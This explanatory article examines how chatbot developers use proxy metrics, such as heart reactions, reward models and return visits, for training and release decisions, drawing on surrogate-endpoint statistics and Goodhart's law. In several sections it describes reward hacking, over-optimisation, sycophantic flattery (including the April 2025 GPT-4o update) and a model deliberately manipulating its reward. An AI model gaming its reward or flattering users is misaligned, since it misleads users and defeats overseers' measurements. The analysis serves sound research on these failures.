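# Proxy metrics as reward and evaluation signals for conversational AI: validity and exploitability

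## What a proxy metric is and how it is used

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of an outcome that is slow, expensive or impossible to measure. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Companies that run chatbots want replies to benefit users (the target outcome), but they have no way to measure this across millions of conversations. So they count emoji reactions, thumbs-up and return visits, or have another model grade the replies. They can then use the same metrics to decide which version of the chatbot users get and to reward the model in training, though a metric that measures the outcome well may still work badly for those two purposes.

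### One reply and its stand-ins

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to write to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the chatbot drafts a letter. The reply was useful if the letter was accurate and helped get the boiler fixed, but the developer almost never learns whether it was.

Whether the tenant returns to the assistant is an indirect measure of that benefit. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the reasoning that people return to a useful product, and cares less about time spent or clicks. However, return visits take days or weeks to observe, and they reflect a person's whole experience of the product, so nobody can trace one to the boiler letter.

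A reaction to the reply is quicker and more specific. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. The heart arrives during the conversation and applies to one reply, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. Because hearts are so rare, the last proxy is a model that predicts the probability of a heart from the conversation. It can score any reply, including replies no user has seen.

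The developer therefore uses a predicted reaction as a proxy for an actual reaction, which is a proxy for a return visit, which is a proxy for benefit to the user. Each link can fail separately. People return out of habit, or because the first answer didn't work. They give hearts to replies with a pleasant tone. The prediction can be wrong for kinds of reply that were rare in its training data. Even strong correlations at each link don't guarantee a correlation across the whole chain. If one quantity correlates with a second at 0.7, and the second with a third at 0.7, the first and third may have no correlation at all. Han and colleagues call the reactions practical proxies and don't claim to optimise satisfaction itself.

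### How a score trains a chat model

After its initial training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard three-step method for turning it into a chatbot. Engineers first train the model on examples of questions and answers. They then collect human judgements of replies and use those judgements to train a reward model. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give replies that the reward model scores highly.

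The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer puts out a single number. In the common version, annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training adjusts the scores *r* so that they reproduce those choices, with

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The model predicts that annotators are equally likely to prefer A or B if the two have equal scores, and that they will prefer A about 88 per cent of the time if it scores two points higher. Each heart applies to a single response rather than a comparison, so a reward model for hearts instead learns to predict whether a response will receive one.

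In the reinforcement learning step, the model being trained (the policy) writes replies to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This repeats thousands of times, and no human checks whether the high-scoring replies are good. As Lambert points out, the procedure also relies on the assumption that judgements from hired labellers in a controlled setting match what users want.

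A simpler method, best-of-n, uses the same score without changing the model. The system draws *n* replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A technical post by OpenAI from the GPT-3 period reports that this can compete with reinforcement learning. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because making 64 attempts let it visit many more websites.

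To compare methods, researchers need a measure of how hard each one pushes. The usual choice is the KL divergence between the new distribution of replies, P, and the starting model's distribution, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

To calculate the KL divergence, one samples replies from the new model, divides each reply's probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the models are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. For example, if a system keeps drawing replies from the starting model until one falls into a set that the model hits once in a hundred tries, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

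For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence above by log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.64 nats for four draws and 3.2 for sixty-four. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this bound can be loose, because the exact divergence can level off while the formula keeps growing. In OpenAI's work on summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach the same divergence. The two methods can have different effects at the same divergence, however, and OpenAI found best-of-n more efficient per nat when the total is small.

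Most training runs subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the model being trained and the starting model. The further a reply departs from what the starting model would be likely to write, the higher it must score to get the same net reward.

### Offline evaluation and A/B tests

Before release, a developer can run every candidate model on a fixed set of prompts, score the replies and compare the averages. Han and colleagues did this with 10,000 prompts, scoring each reply by the predicted probability of a heart reaction. Offline scoring takes few resources, is repeatable and exposes nobody to a bad model. But no users take part, so the prompts stay the same whatever the model replies, and the scorer only estimates how a user would react.

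In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns real users to the current version or a new one and compares the two on an online metric, such as the share of messages that get a heart. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. How large the difference has to be depends on the metric. Han and colleagues gave each version at least a million prompts, which at one heart per thousand messages means about a thousand hearts per version. With that many hearts, two identical models would often differ by several per cent, and only a gap of roughly 9 per cent or more would be significant by the usual standard. This threshold assumes that prompts are independent, so it is probably too low when one person sends many of them.

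A successful A/B test shows that the new model caused more hearts, but it adds no evidence that more hearts mean more benefit to users.

### Watching, gating and training

Developers can put one and the same number to three uses, and the optimisation pressure rises from each to the next.

The mildest use of a proxy metric is monitoring. The heart rate appears on a dashboard and someone investigates when it drops. No decision follows from it automatically, so there is almost no pressure to optimize it.

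When a metric is used as a release gate, a candidate model ships only if its score clears a threshold or beats the current model's. Training gives the score the most influence, because it then shapes every update to the model's parameters. Meta used the same metric, its predicted-heart score, for both offline evaluation and training, and also proposed it as a release gate.

Using a score as a gate also optimises for it, so a chatbot can drift towards whatever raises the score even if nobody trains on it. A team that builds ten candidates and ships the highest scorer is running best-of-10 on whole models, which is up to 1.4 nats of selection by the bound above. If the team does this every month and builds each month's candidates from the last winner, the selection can total about 17 nats in a year. These nats measure selection among models, so they are not directly comparable with the 10 nats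 of movement in replies.

The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that using a proxy as a gate differs in kind from training on it. Its example is a detector for models whose goals depart from what their developers intended. If a developer draws models from a fixed process until one passes, the accepted model is as likely to be good as any other passing model from that process, so passing remains useful evidence. Training on the detector changes the process, so the earlier probability no longer applies, and the post calls this use "doomed". A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes such a clean division because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for good behaviour. Developers therefore have to choose which proxies to train on and which to hold in reserve, and that choice determines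 what they can still measure.

The first post seems right about independent draws from a fixed process. Its argument weakens once engineers read the scores of rejected candidates and adjust the next recipe to score better, because the process is then no longer fixed. If a team uses the gate this way every week, it starts to resemble slow, manual training.

### Validity and exploitability

A score is valid if it measures or predicts the target outcome, and exploitable if something can raise it without improving that outcome. A score can be both highly valid and highly exploitable, because validity is always relative to some set of replies, normally the ones that existing models produce, and other replies may raise the score without improving the outcome.

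*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a starting policy. The two may differ by any amount in situations that the policy rarely or never reaches. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the starting one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps this definition. It is stricter than exploitability, which requires only that the proxy score rise without a gain in true reward.

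An invented example shows how far apart the two properties can lie. Suppose the starting model answers the tenant in three ways. Sixty per cent of its replies are useful letters, which score 0.8. Nearly all the others are poor letters, which score 0.2. One reply in a thousand contains no letter at all, only warm praise for the tenant's courage, and scores 1.0. Let a useful letter have a benefit of 1 and anything else a benefit of 0. Across the model's replies, score and benefit correlate at 0.996, which any analyst would take for near-perfect validity. Now apply best-of-n:

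| Replies drawn | Average score of the reply kept | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Light selection helps a lot because it filters out the poor letters. Heavy selection removes that benefit, even though the score keeps rising. The scoring rule is the same in both cases, but the extra draws turn up replies so rare that they had almost no weight in the correlation. The same problem affects gates. The letters accepted by a gate set at 0.8 or more are almost always useful, but a stricter gate at 0.9 accepts no useful letters.

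In the later stage, which researchers call over-optimisation, the proxy still rises while the target outcome stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model earns higher scores on new prompts too, so testing it on them with the same scorer will not expose the problem, and detecting it requires a different measure of the outcome.

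### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975, in an article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who quote this wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways the collapse can happen. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities are real rather than spurious correlations. They depend, however, on the institutions in force when someone collected the data. For a chatbot score, the closest equivalent to those institutions is the model that wrote the replies, which training replaces with a new one.

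The popular form of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*, which drew on a similar line by Keith Hoskin. It is easier to remember than Goodhart's version but somewhat too strong. Goodhart described a tendency under pressure, so the effect can depend on the amount of pressure. In the example above, the measure was still a good target for four draws.

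Several kinds of evidence address how far a real score can be optimized before it stops tracking its target. Mathematical results establish what must or can happen under stated assumptions, but not which assumptions fit a given chatbot. In laboratory experiments, researchers can measure both the proxy and the target, usually by treating a second model's scores as the target. Production training runs involve real users and real metrics, but rarely any measure of whether users benefit. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic (given to flattering and agreeing with users), is a documented failure that lets researchers examine an actual release decision. Audits of automated judges and public leaderboards test how easily a developer can raise a score that others use to decide whether a model is good enough. Only studies of users can check whether the replies people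 like and come back for are the ones that benefit them.

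## When a correlated stand-in can replace the real outcome

A correlation between hearts and benefit describes the replies and users a developer already has. To choose a new model by its hearts, the developer needs to know whether a change that raises hearts also raises benefit. Medical statisticians have long worked on the same problem, because drug trials often cannot run long enough to count deaths. They call a quick measurement a surrogate when it replaces the real outcome in judging a treatment. Some surrogates correlate well with the outcome but still lead to the wrong conclusion about the treatment.

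### High correlation, opposite effects

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a very small model in which this happens:

S = A + αX + noise

Y = −A + αX + noise

S is the surrogate and Y is the outcome. A coin toss sets the action A to 1 (treated) or 0 (untreated). X is a trait of the person, also 0 or 1 with equal chance. The two noise terms are independent with variance 1. For a chatbot, A could be a switch to a more flattering model, S a satisfaction score, Y the benefit to the user, and X whether the user asked an easy question.

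A and X each have variance 1/4, so S and Y each have variance (α² + 5)/4. Their covariance is α²/4 from X, which moves them together, minus 1/4 from A, which moves them apart. Dividing one by the other gives

correlation = (α² − 1) / (α² + 5).

At α = 10 this is 99/105, or 0.94. But the action raises S by 1 and lowers Y by 1 for every user, so a developer who switched models because S rose would harm them all.

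The shared cause X produces the correlation between S and Y. Scores (S) and benefit (Y) are both higher on easy questions than on hard ones, and this variation is large enough to hide the much smaller effect of the action. Among users with the same X, the correlation between S and Y is −0.2, so in principle one could control for X. But the shared causes behind a chatbot's ratings, such as the user's mood, the difficulty of the question, and how much the person already knew, are numerous and mostly unrecorded. An A/B test that measured only S would confirm that S went up, but would not show how Y changed.

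Checking the correlation separately for each version of the model is not enough either. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the stand-in S and the real outcome Y have a correlation of β²/(β² + 4) in both the treated and untreated groups, or 0.96 when β = 10. The treatment still moves S and Y in opposite directions. A team could therefore find the same strong correlation between ratings and benefit for the old model and the new one, and still choose the worse model by choosing the one with higher ratings.

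### The Prentice criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogates. By his definition, as *Informed decision‐making* reports it, a valid test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks the standard into four conditions. The treatment affects the outcome, the treatment affects the surrogate, the outcome depends on the surrogate, and, once the surrogate is known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome:

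P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

This last condition is the most important. For hearts, it requires that replies with a heart helped users equally often whether the old model or the new one wrote them, and likewise for replies without a heart. It fails in the first model above, where treated users have a lower Y than untreated users at any given S. A marker may also meet the conditions for one intervention but not another. Hearts, for example, could be a fair surrogate for judging a faster chatbot but a bad one for judging a friendlier one.

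*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard "very high, and probably unrealistic". It is also hard to check. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) describes a treatment T that affects the outcome Y only through the surrogate S, while a hidden trait U raises both S and Y: S = T + U and Y = S + U. Substituting U = S − T gives Y = 2S − T. An analyst who compares treated and untreated people with the same S would conclude that the treatment lowers the outcome by 1, when it raises it by 1. The error arises because treated people have less U than untreated people with the same S.

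Hearts also differ from medical surrogates, which are often plausible steps between the drug and the outcome. A heart is only a reaction to the reply. If the tenant's boiler gets fixed, it is because of the letter, not the heart. The criterion could therefore hold only if reactions captured everything about a reply that matters for its benefit, which is unlikely for such a rare signal.

Statisticians call one severe kind of surrogate failure the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse overall. Its example is a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. The drug reduced the arrhythmias but increased deaths.

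The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested two such drugs, encainide and flecainide. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled 1,498 patients between six days and two years after a heart attack, all with at least six premature beats an hour. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but the risk of such a death was 3.6 times as high on them as on placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors later extended this result to heart patients quite unlike those in the trial, so evidence against a surrogate can also be applied too widely.

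The paradox can arise in several ways. A treatment can affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. A hidden cause can raise both the surrogate and the outcome, as X does above. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's conditions do not account for such causes. The treatment can also raise the surrogate in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. For example, a chatbot update might lengthen conversations for users who gain nothing from longer ones and slightly shorten them for users who do benefit.

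### Bing's queries and revenue

Company metrics can fail in the same way even in a properly randomised experiment. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Microsoft's search engine Bing show very poor results to some users. In the group with the bug, distinct queries per user rose by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these were now more relevant relative to the search results. Executives at the time tracked Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search, and judging the experiment by those metrics would have favoured keeping the bug.

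To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

The design of an experiment fixes the number of users. Queries per session can mislead, since a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. The team therefore made sessions per user the key metric. This choice assumes that satisfied users come back more often, which is reasonable, though the bug didn't test it.

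The number of messages per conversation has the same defect in a chatbot. A tenant who gets a useless first draft will send more messages than one whose first draft works. Return visits, which OpenAI says it watches, correspond to sessions per user and rest on the same assumption.

### The surrogate index

Short-term metrics can also work well. *The Boston Globe* wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount in order to earn the most over three years, and it could not wait three years to find out. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, solved this with a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome from several early signals S and known traits X. They fitted it on older records, H, in which the outcome was already known:

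index = E_H[Y | S, X].

Under three assumptions, every rule for choosing actions provably has the same average value on the index as on the true outcome. The rule that maximises the index therefore also maximises the outcome, which is what a developer who trains on a proxy hopes for.

The first two conditions are ignorability and positivity. Ignorability requires that chance assign the actions among people with the same known traits. Positivity requires that every action have some probability of reaching every kind of person. An A/B test of two chatbots satisfies both conditions. Training does not, because the policy can move to replies that the model that generated the data almost never wrote. A chatbot chooses among all possible texts, while the *Globe* chose between one discount and nothing in its first experiment and among six offers and nothing in its second.

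Surrogacy applies Prentice's last condition to the whole set of signals. Once the signals and traits are known, knowing the action must not help predict the outcome any further. A richer set of signals makes this more plausible, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test it directly. Training violates the condition if it changes something that matters to users but doesn't affect the recorded signals. For example, if a new model cites housing law more confidently and less accurately, tenants may react and return just as before, at least until a letter that relies on those citations fails.

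Comparability requires the signals to predict the outcome in the experiment exactly as they did in the old records. Yang and colleagues imagine a newspaper with certain sections that normally only devoted subscribers read. If an offer leads less devoted subscribers to read those sections, reading them no longer indicates devotion. Training on hearts directly threatens this assumption. Once a model has learnt to end its replies with an affectionate line that draws hearts, a heart no longer indicates what it did when the developer fitted the index.

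Choosing the best action requires weaker assumptions than estimating its effect, so Yang and colleagues also prove a version of their result that replaces surrogacy and comparability with sign preservation. This assumption only requires the index to be right about which action is better, for each kind of person and each pair of actions. Any loss comes from people for whom the index picks the wrong action, and equals the difference in outcome between the right action and the wrong one. This is reassuring for choosing between two very different models, but less so for training, where the algorithm compares huge numbers of similar replies and a small bias can reverse the order of two of them.

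Sign preservation also stops being enough when only some people can get the treatment. In the budget example from Xu and colleagues, the treatment raises the surrogate by α + βX and the outcome by α − βX. Take α = 3 and β = 2. Users with X = 0 gain 3 on both measures, and users with X = 1 gain 5 on the surrogate but only 1 on the outcome. Everybody benefits, so the signs agree. Now suppose the developer has enough computing power to give half the users a better model:

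| How the developer picks the half | Who gets the better model | Average benefit per treated user |
|---|---|---|
| By the true outcome | Users with X = 0 | 3 |
| At random | An even mix | 2 |
| By the surrogate | Users with X = 1 | 1 |

Choosing by the surrogate does worse than choosing at random. A team that can ship only one of several candidate models faces a similar problem, because the candidate with the largest gain in hearts may bring the smallest gain in benefit, even if all of them are improvements. Xu and colleagues propose grading surrogates by comparing the choices they lead to with the best rule, random choice and doing nothing. To do this, a developer needs real outcomes from at least one dataset that covers the same actions.

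Yang and colleagues could make such a check because they waited for 18 months of revenue data. Their first *Globe* experiment covered about 45,000 subscribers and cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for 806 of them for eight weeks. The index combined revenue and reading habits from the first six months, and the researchers later compared the choices based on it with actual revenue over the full period. Discount rules learnt from the index beat the existing practice of giving no discounts, except when the index used only the first month of data. That month ended before the discount did, so the data couldn't show how subscribers reacted when the price went back up.

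Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice. The index used nearly the same early data but weighted them by how they had predicted later revenue. The six-month index earned $8 less per subscriber than a rule learnt from the true 18-month revenue, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. That is a good result for a surrogate, though it doesn't rule out a real loss. Yang and colleagues warn that it may not hold for very different kinds of action.

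### What a broken assumption costs

Real surrogates are likely to break these assumptions at least slightly, so the size of the resulting error matters. Chen compared seven methods on eleven kinds of simulated experiment. The main setting has 10,000 users, all with the short-term signal but only a fifth with the long-term outcome, as happens when most users joined too recently for it to be measured.

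With a valid surrogate, the index had about a third of the error of using the known outcomes alone, and less than a fifth when outcomes were known for only one user in twenty. A more cautious method, PPI++, also makes predictions for everyone but uses the known outcomes to estimate and correct the error in those predictions. Developers can calibrate automated judges against human ratings on the same principle. In the main setting, PPI++ cut the error by a factor of only 1.4.

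The ranking reverses when part of the treatment's effect bypasses the surrogate. The table gives the share of 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true effect. This share should be about 95 per cent.

| Share of the effect that bypasses the surrogate | Surrogate index | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 95.7% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

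Chen then examined whether an analyst would notice the error by comparing the index's estimate with that of PPI++, since a large gap suggests that something is wrong. With 10,000 users, when about 9 to 37 per cent of the effect bypasses the surrogate, the index's intervals are right less than 90 per cent of the time and the check flags a problem in fewer than half of the experiments. With 100,000 users, this range shifts to between 3 and 16 per cent. It doesn't disappear, because a larger sample also narrows the intervals, so a smaller bias can make them wrong. In data from a real email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index was off by 25 per cent and its intervals were right 7 per cent of the time, but the check flagged a problem in only 11 per cent of the random splits.

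PPI++'s guarantee requires that the users with known outcomes be a random sample, but they are usually the ones who joined first. When Chen simulated an effect that grew over the enrolment period through a path the surrogate did not capture, PPI++ underestimated it by about 34 per cent, as did the estimate from known outcomes alone. A chatbot whose influence on people grows over weeks could produce this kind of error.

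Chen's results are more favourable to proxies when the only decision is whether to ship a change. He simulated portfolios of 200 small experiments, half of them with no true effect, and launched every change with a significantly positive estimate. With a valid surrogate, decisions based on the index missed 40 per cent of the gain that perfect decisions would have brought. Decisions based only on the known outcomes missed 83 per cent, mainly because small real improvements rarely reached significance. Chen then made the surrogate point the wrong way in a tenth of the experiments. The index's loss rose to 55 per cent, still below the 72 per cent for PPI++, but harmful launches rose from about one per four portfolios to more than three per portfolio.

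Basing release decisions on a decent proxy can work better than waiting for a noisy outcome, provided that the two rarely move in opposite directions and no single such case does great harm. A company that worries more about one very bad release than about many small missed gains should give those cases more weight.

### Correlation across past experiments

Past experiments are a developer's best evidence of how rare reversals are. An individual-level correlation, with one data point per reply or user, measures whether people who gave hearts also benefited. To measure whether changes that raised hearts also raised benefit, a developer needs an experiment-level correlation, with one data point per A/B test. Random assignment makes X equally common, on average, in both arms of each test, so X doesn't contribute to the difference between them. In the first model from Xu and colleagues, individual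 data show a correlation of 0.94, but a single large experiment would show the surrogate S rising and the outcome Y falling. The 0.95 that Han and colleagues report for their heart model comes from an experiment-level backtest, though with hearts as the outcome.

In small experiments, the individual-level correlation can reappear in the measured differences between arms. If chance puts a few more people with easy questions into one arm, both metrics rise there. If a developer ran thirty tests comparing two identical models on users like those in that first model, with α = 10, the measured differences in S and Y would correlate at about 0.96. Very large experiments reduce this problem, as does measuring the proxy on one random half of the users and the outcome on the other.

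Even sound past experiments can validate a surrogate only for the kinds of change they tested. Chen tested a composite proxy, which predicts the effect on the outcome from the effect on the surrogate, using weights fitted to thirty past experiments. The surrogate was valid in all thirty. The composite's intervals contained the true effect 66 per cent of the time when a fifth of a new treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate, and less than 1 per cent of the time when two fifths did. Tests of faster replies and tidier formatting would be similarly uninformative about the first model trained to get heart reactions from users.

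### A short-term metric checked against retention

Pinterest, a platform where people browse and save images, has published a case in which later measurements overturned an earlier success. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for behaviour that predicts whether light users will become regular ones. Among people who had been active on at most one day a week, they identified the roughly 4 per cent who then used the site on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

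Clicking on more images than usual predicted this change, but after the researchers adjusted for how many images each person had seen, it predicted the opposite. The number of images seen had acted much like X, since people who browse more also click more. Saving images was a good sign with or without the adjustment.

The team then added a penalty to the system that ranks images for the home feed, treating an image as a bad recommendation if someone opened it and left within a second. Offline analysis had supported that threshold, and overall home-feed metrics improved in the A/B test. Over a longer period, however, retention fell among less active users, and people used other parts of the site less. The threshold was too long for less active users, whose looks became likely to lead to a save or a click at around half a second, so the penalty had counted some of their normal behaviour as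 failure. With a half-second threshold for this group, a month-long test showed positive trends in daily and weekly use for both groups, and sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.16 per cent.

The faulty penalty had passed an offline screen and looked good in the first results of a randomised test. Pinterest caught the fault by continuing to measure and by looking at groups of users separately. It could do this because its target was retention, which can be measured within weeks.

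## What optimisation does to an imperfect score

Past experiments show how a proxy behaved under changes a company has already tried. Selecting or training on the proxy produces new changes that all favour whatever scores highest. The theory of this process explains why two proxies with the same correlation to the true outcome can lead to very different results.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

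Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a reward model scores each draft of the tenant's letter by its true quality plus a random error. The top-scoring draft is probably good, but its error probably also raised its score, so on average its true quality is lower than its score suggests. Every inexact proxy has this problem to some degree.

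Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation produces replies unlike those in which a feature's relationship to quality was observed. Among ordinary replies, warmer ones may be better, so a reward model that has seen only ordinary replies may learn that more warmth is always good. Training against that reward model then produces replies far warmer than any in its data, and the extra warmth is just flattery. The reward model may have learnt too simple a rule, such as a straight line where the true relationship curves. Or the relationship may change beyond some point, in which case even a perfect fit to the ordinary replies would not help.

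In causal Goodhart, optimisation raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Picking the longest of several ordinary answers still tends to pick an informative one, but a model trained to write long answers can pad them. A chatbot that ends every reply by asking for a heart is a plainer case. Raising the proxy this way can also do harm, as the heart drugs did.

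Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goal. If a company paid outside writers of chatbot characters by the number of hearts their characters received, some would write characters that beg for hearts. The trained model could also be the other party if it deliberately manipulated its reward. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

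These forms often occur together but need different remedies. For example, averaging several scores reduces random error but doesn't prevent padding if all the scores reward length.

### Best-of-16 with a good proxy

The regressional form is the easiest to calculate. Let a reply's true quality V have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is U = V + X, where the error X is independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.48. U and V then have a correlation of 0.9.

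If we draw 16 replies and keep the one with the highest U, its U is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, because that is the expected maximum of 16 draws from a normal distribution. Its average true quality is 0.9 × 1.77 = 1.59. The KL divergence is log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. This formula is exact here because no two replies tie.

In units of true quality, the score has risen by 1.96, of which 1.59 is real improvement and 0.37 is error that happened to be favourable. A developer who treated the whole rise as real would overestimate the improvement by almost a quarter. Selection still improved quality, achieving nine tenths of the 1.77 gain possible with a perfect score. The same fraction holds for 1,000 draws, where the gain is 2.92 out of a possible 3.24.

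Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and quality among the selected replies falls towards zero, but their average quality keeps rising. In the example, the correlation is only 0.54 among the top 1 per cent of replies by score. A weak correlation among the best-scoring replies therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has gone too far. Their result also holds when the error depends on quality, as long as the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than the error does.

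### The same correlation with rare, large errors

In the next example, the correlation is still 0.9 and only the shape of the error changes. The score is exactly right for 999 replies in 1,000 and about 15 points too high for the remaining one, whatever its quality. The table gives the average true quality of the reply that best-of-n keeps.

| Replies drawn | Normal errors | Rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
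| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

A team that compared the two proxies using 16 draws would slightly prefer the one with rare errors. With 1,000 draws, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one reply is overrated, and this proxy always picks an overrated reply if there is one. With 100,000 draws, about a hundred replies are overrated and the proxy picks the best of them, so quality partly recovers.

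Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state that for any bounded true reward, the average under best-of-n follows one of four patterns: steady gain, steady loss, gain then loss, or loss then gain. The average in the right-hand column changes direction twice, and would still do so if quality were capped at six standard deviations either way. Their result therefore needs a further condition on how quality varies with the score. Without one, a developer who finds a single peak can't assume that the curve has no other turning point.

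### Catastrophic Goodhart

Quality recovers in that example because all the large errors are the same size. It might not recover if optimisation can always find larger errors. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks faster than any such exponential.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also treats the proxy as true quality plus error. It proves that if the two are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of replies scoring above a threshold returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because extreme scores then nearly always come from extreme errors, which carry no information about quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality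 has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit. "Catastrophic" here means losing the whole gain, not falling below the starting model's average.

A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to where it started, may not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

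Suppose that a fraction 1/x³ of the starting model's replies score above x, for every x from 1 upwards. One reply in a billion then scores above 1,000. If training makes the model give such replies 1 per cent of the time, the average score rises by 15 points, or 17 standard deviations, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the starting model. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations. Now suppose that the model instead gives replies that score above a million, but only once in 10,000 times. The average rises by 150 points and the divergence falls to 0.003 nats. More extreme hacks therefore need less KL divergence. Average quality hardly changes, because nearly all replies are the same as before.

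The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, in which case quality may still improve. They are more worried about training runs that hold the divergence at a fixed value. A model can then keep raising its reward by making rare hacks more severe, and can give up quality to stay within the limit.

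They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it for 1 per cent of replies would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02. These results are somewhat reassuring about the two reward models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

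Light-tailed errors don't ensure that stronger selection keeps raising quality if the error depends on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the score is exact for very good and very bad replies but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from the middling replies, so even extreme selection can't raise average quality more than one standard deviation above the original average. The paper gives this limit as zero, but it is one because selection still favours the better of the middling replies. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why experiments find over-optimisation even though reward models appear to have light tails.

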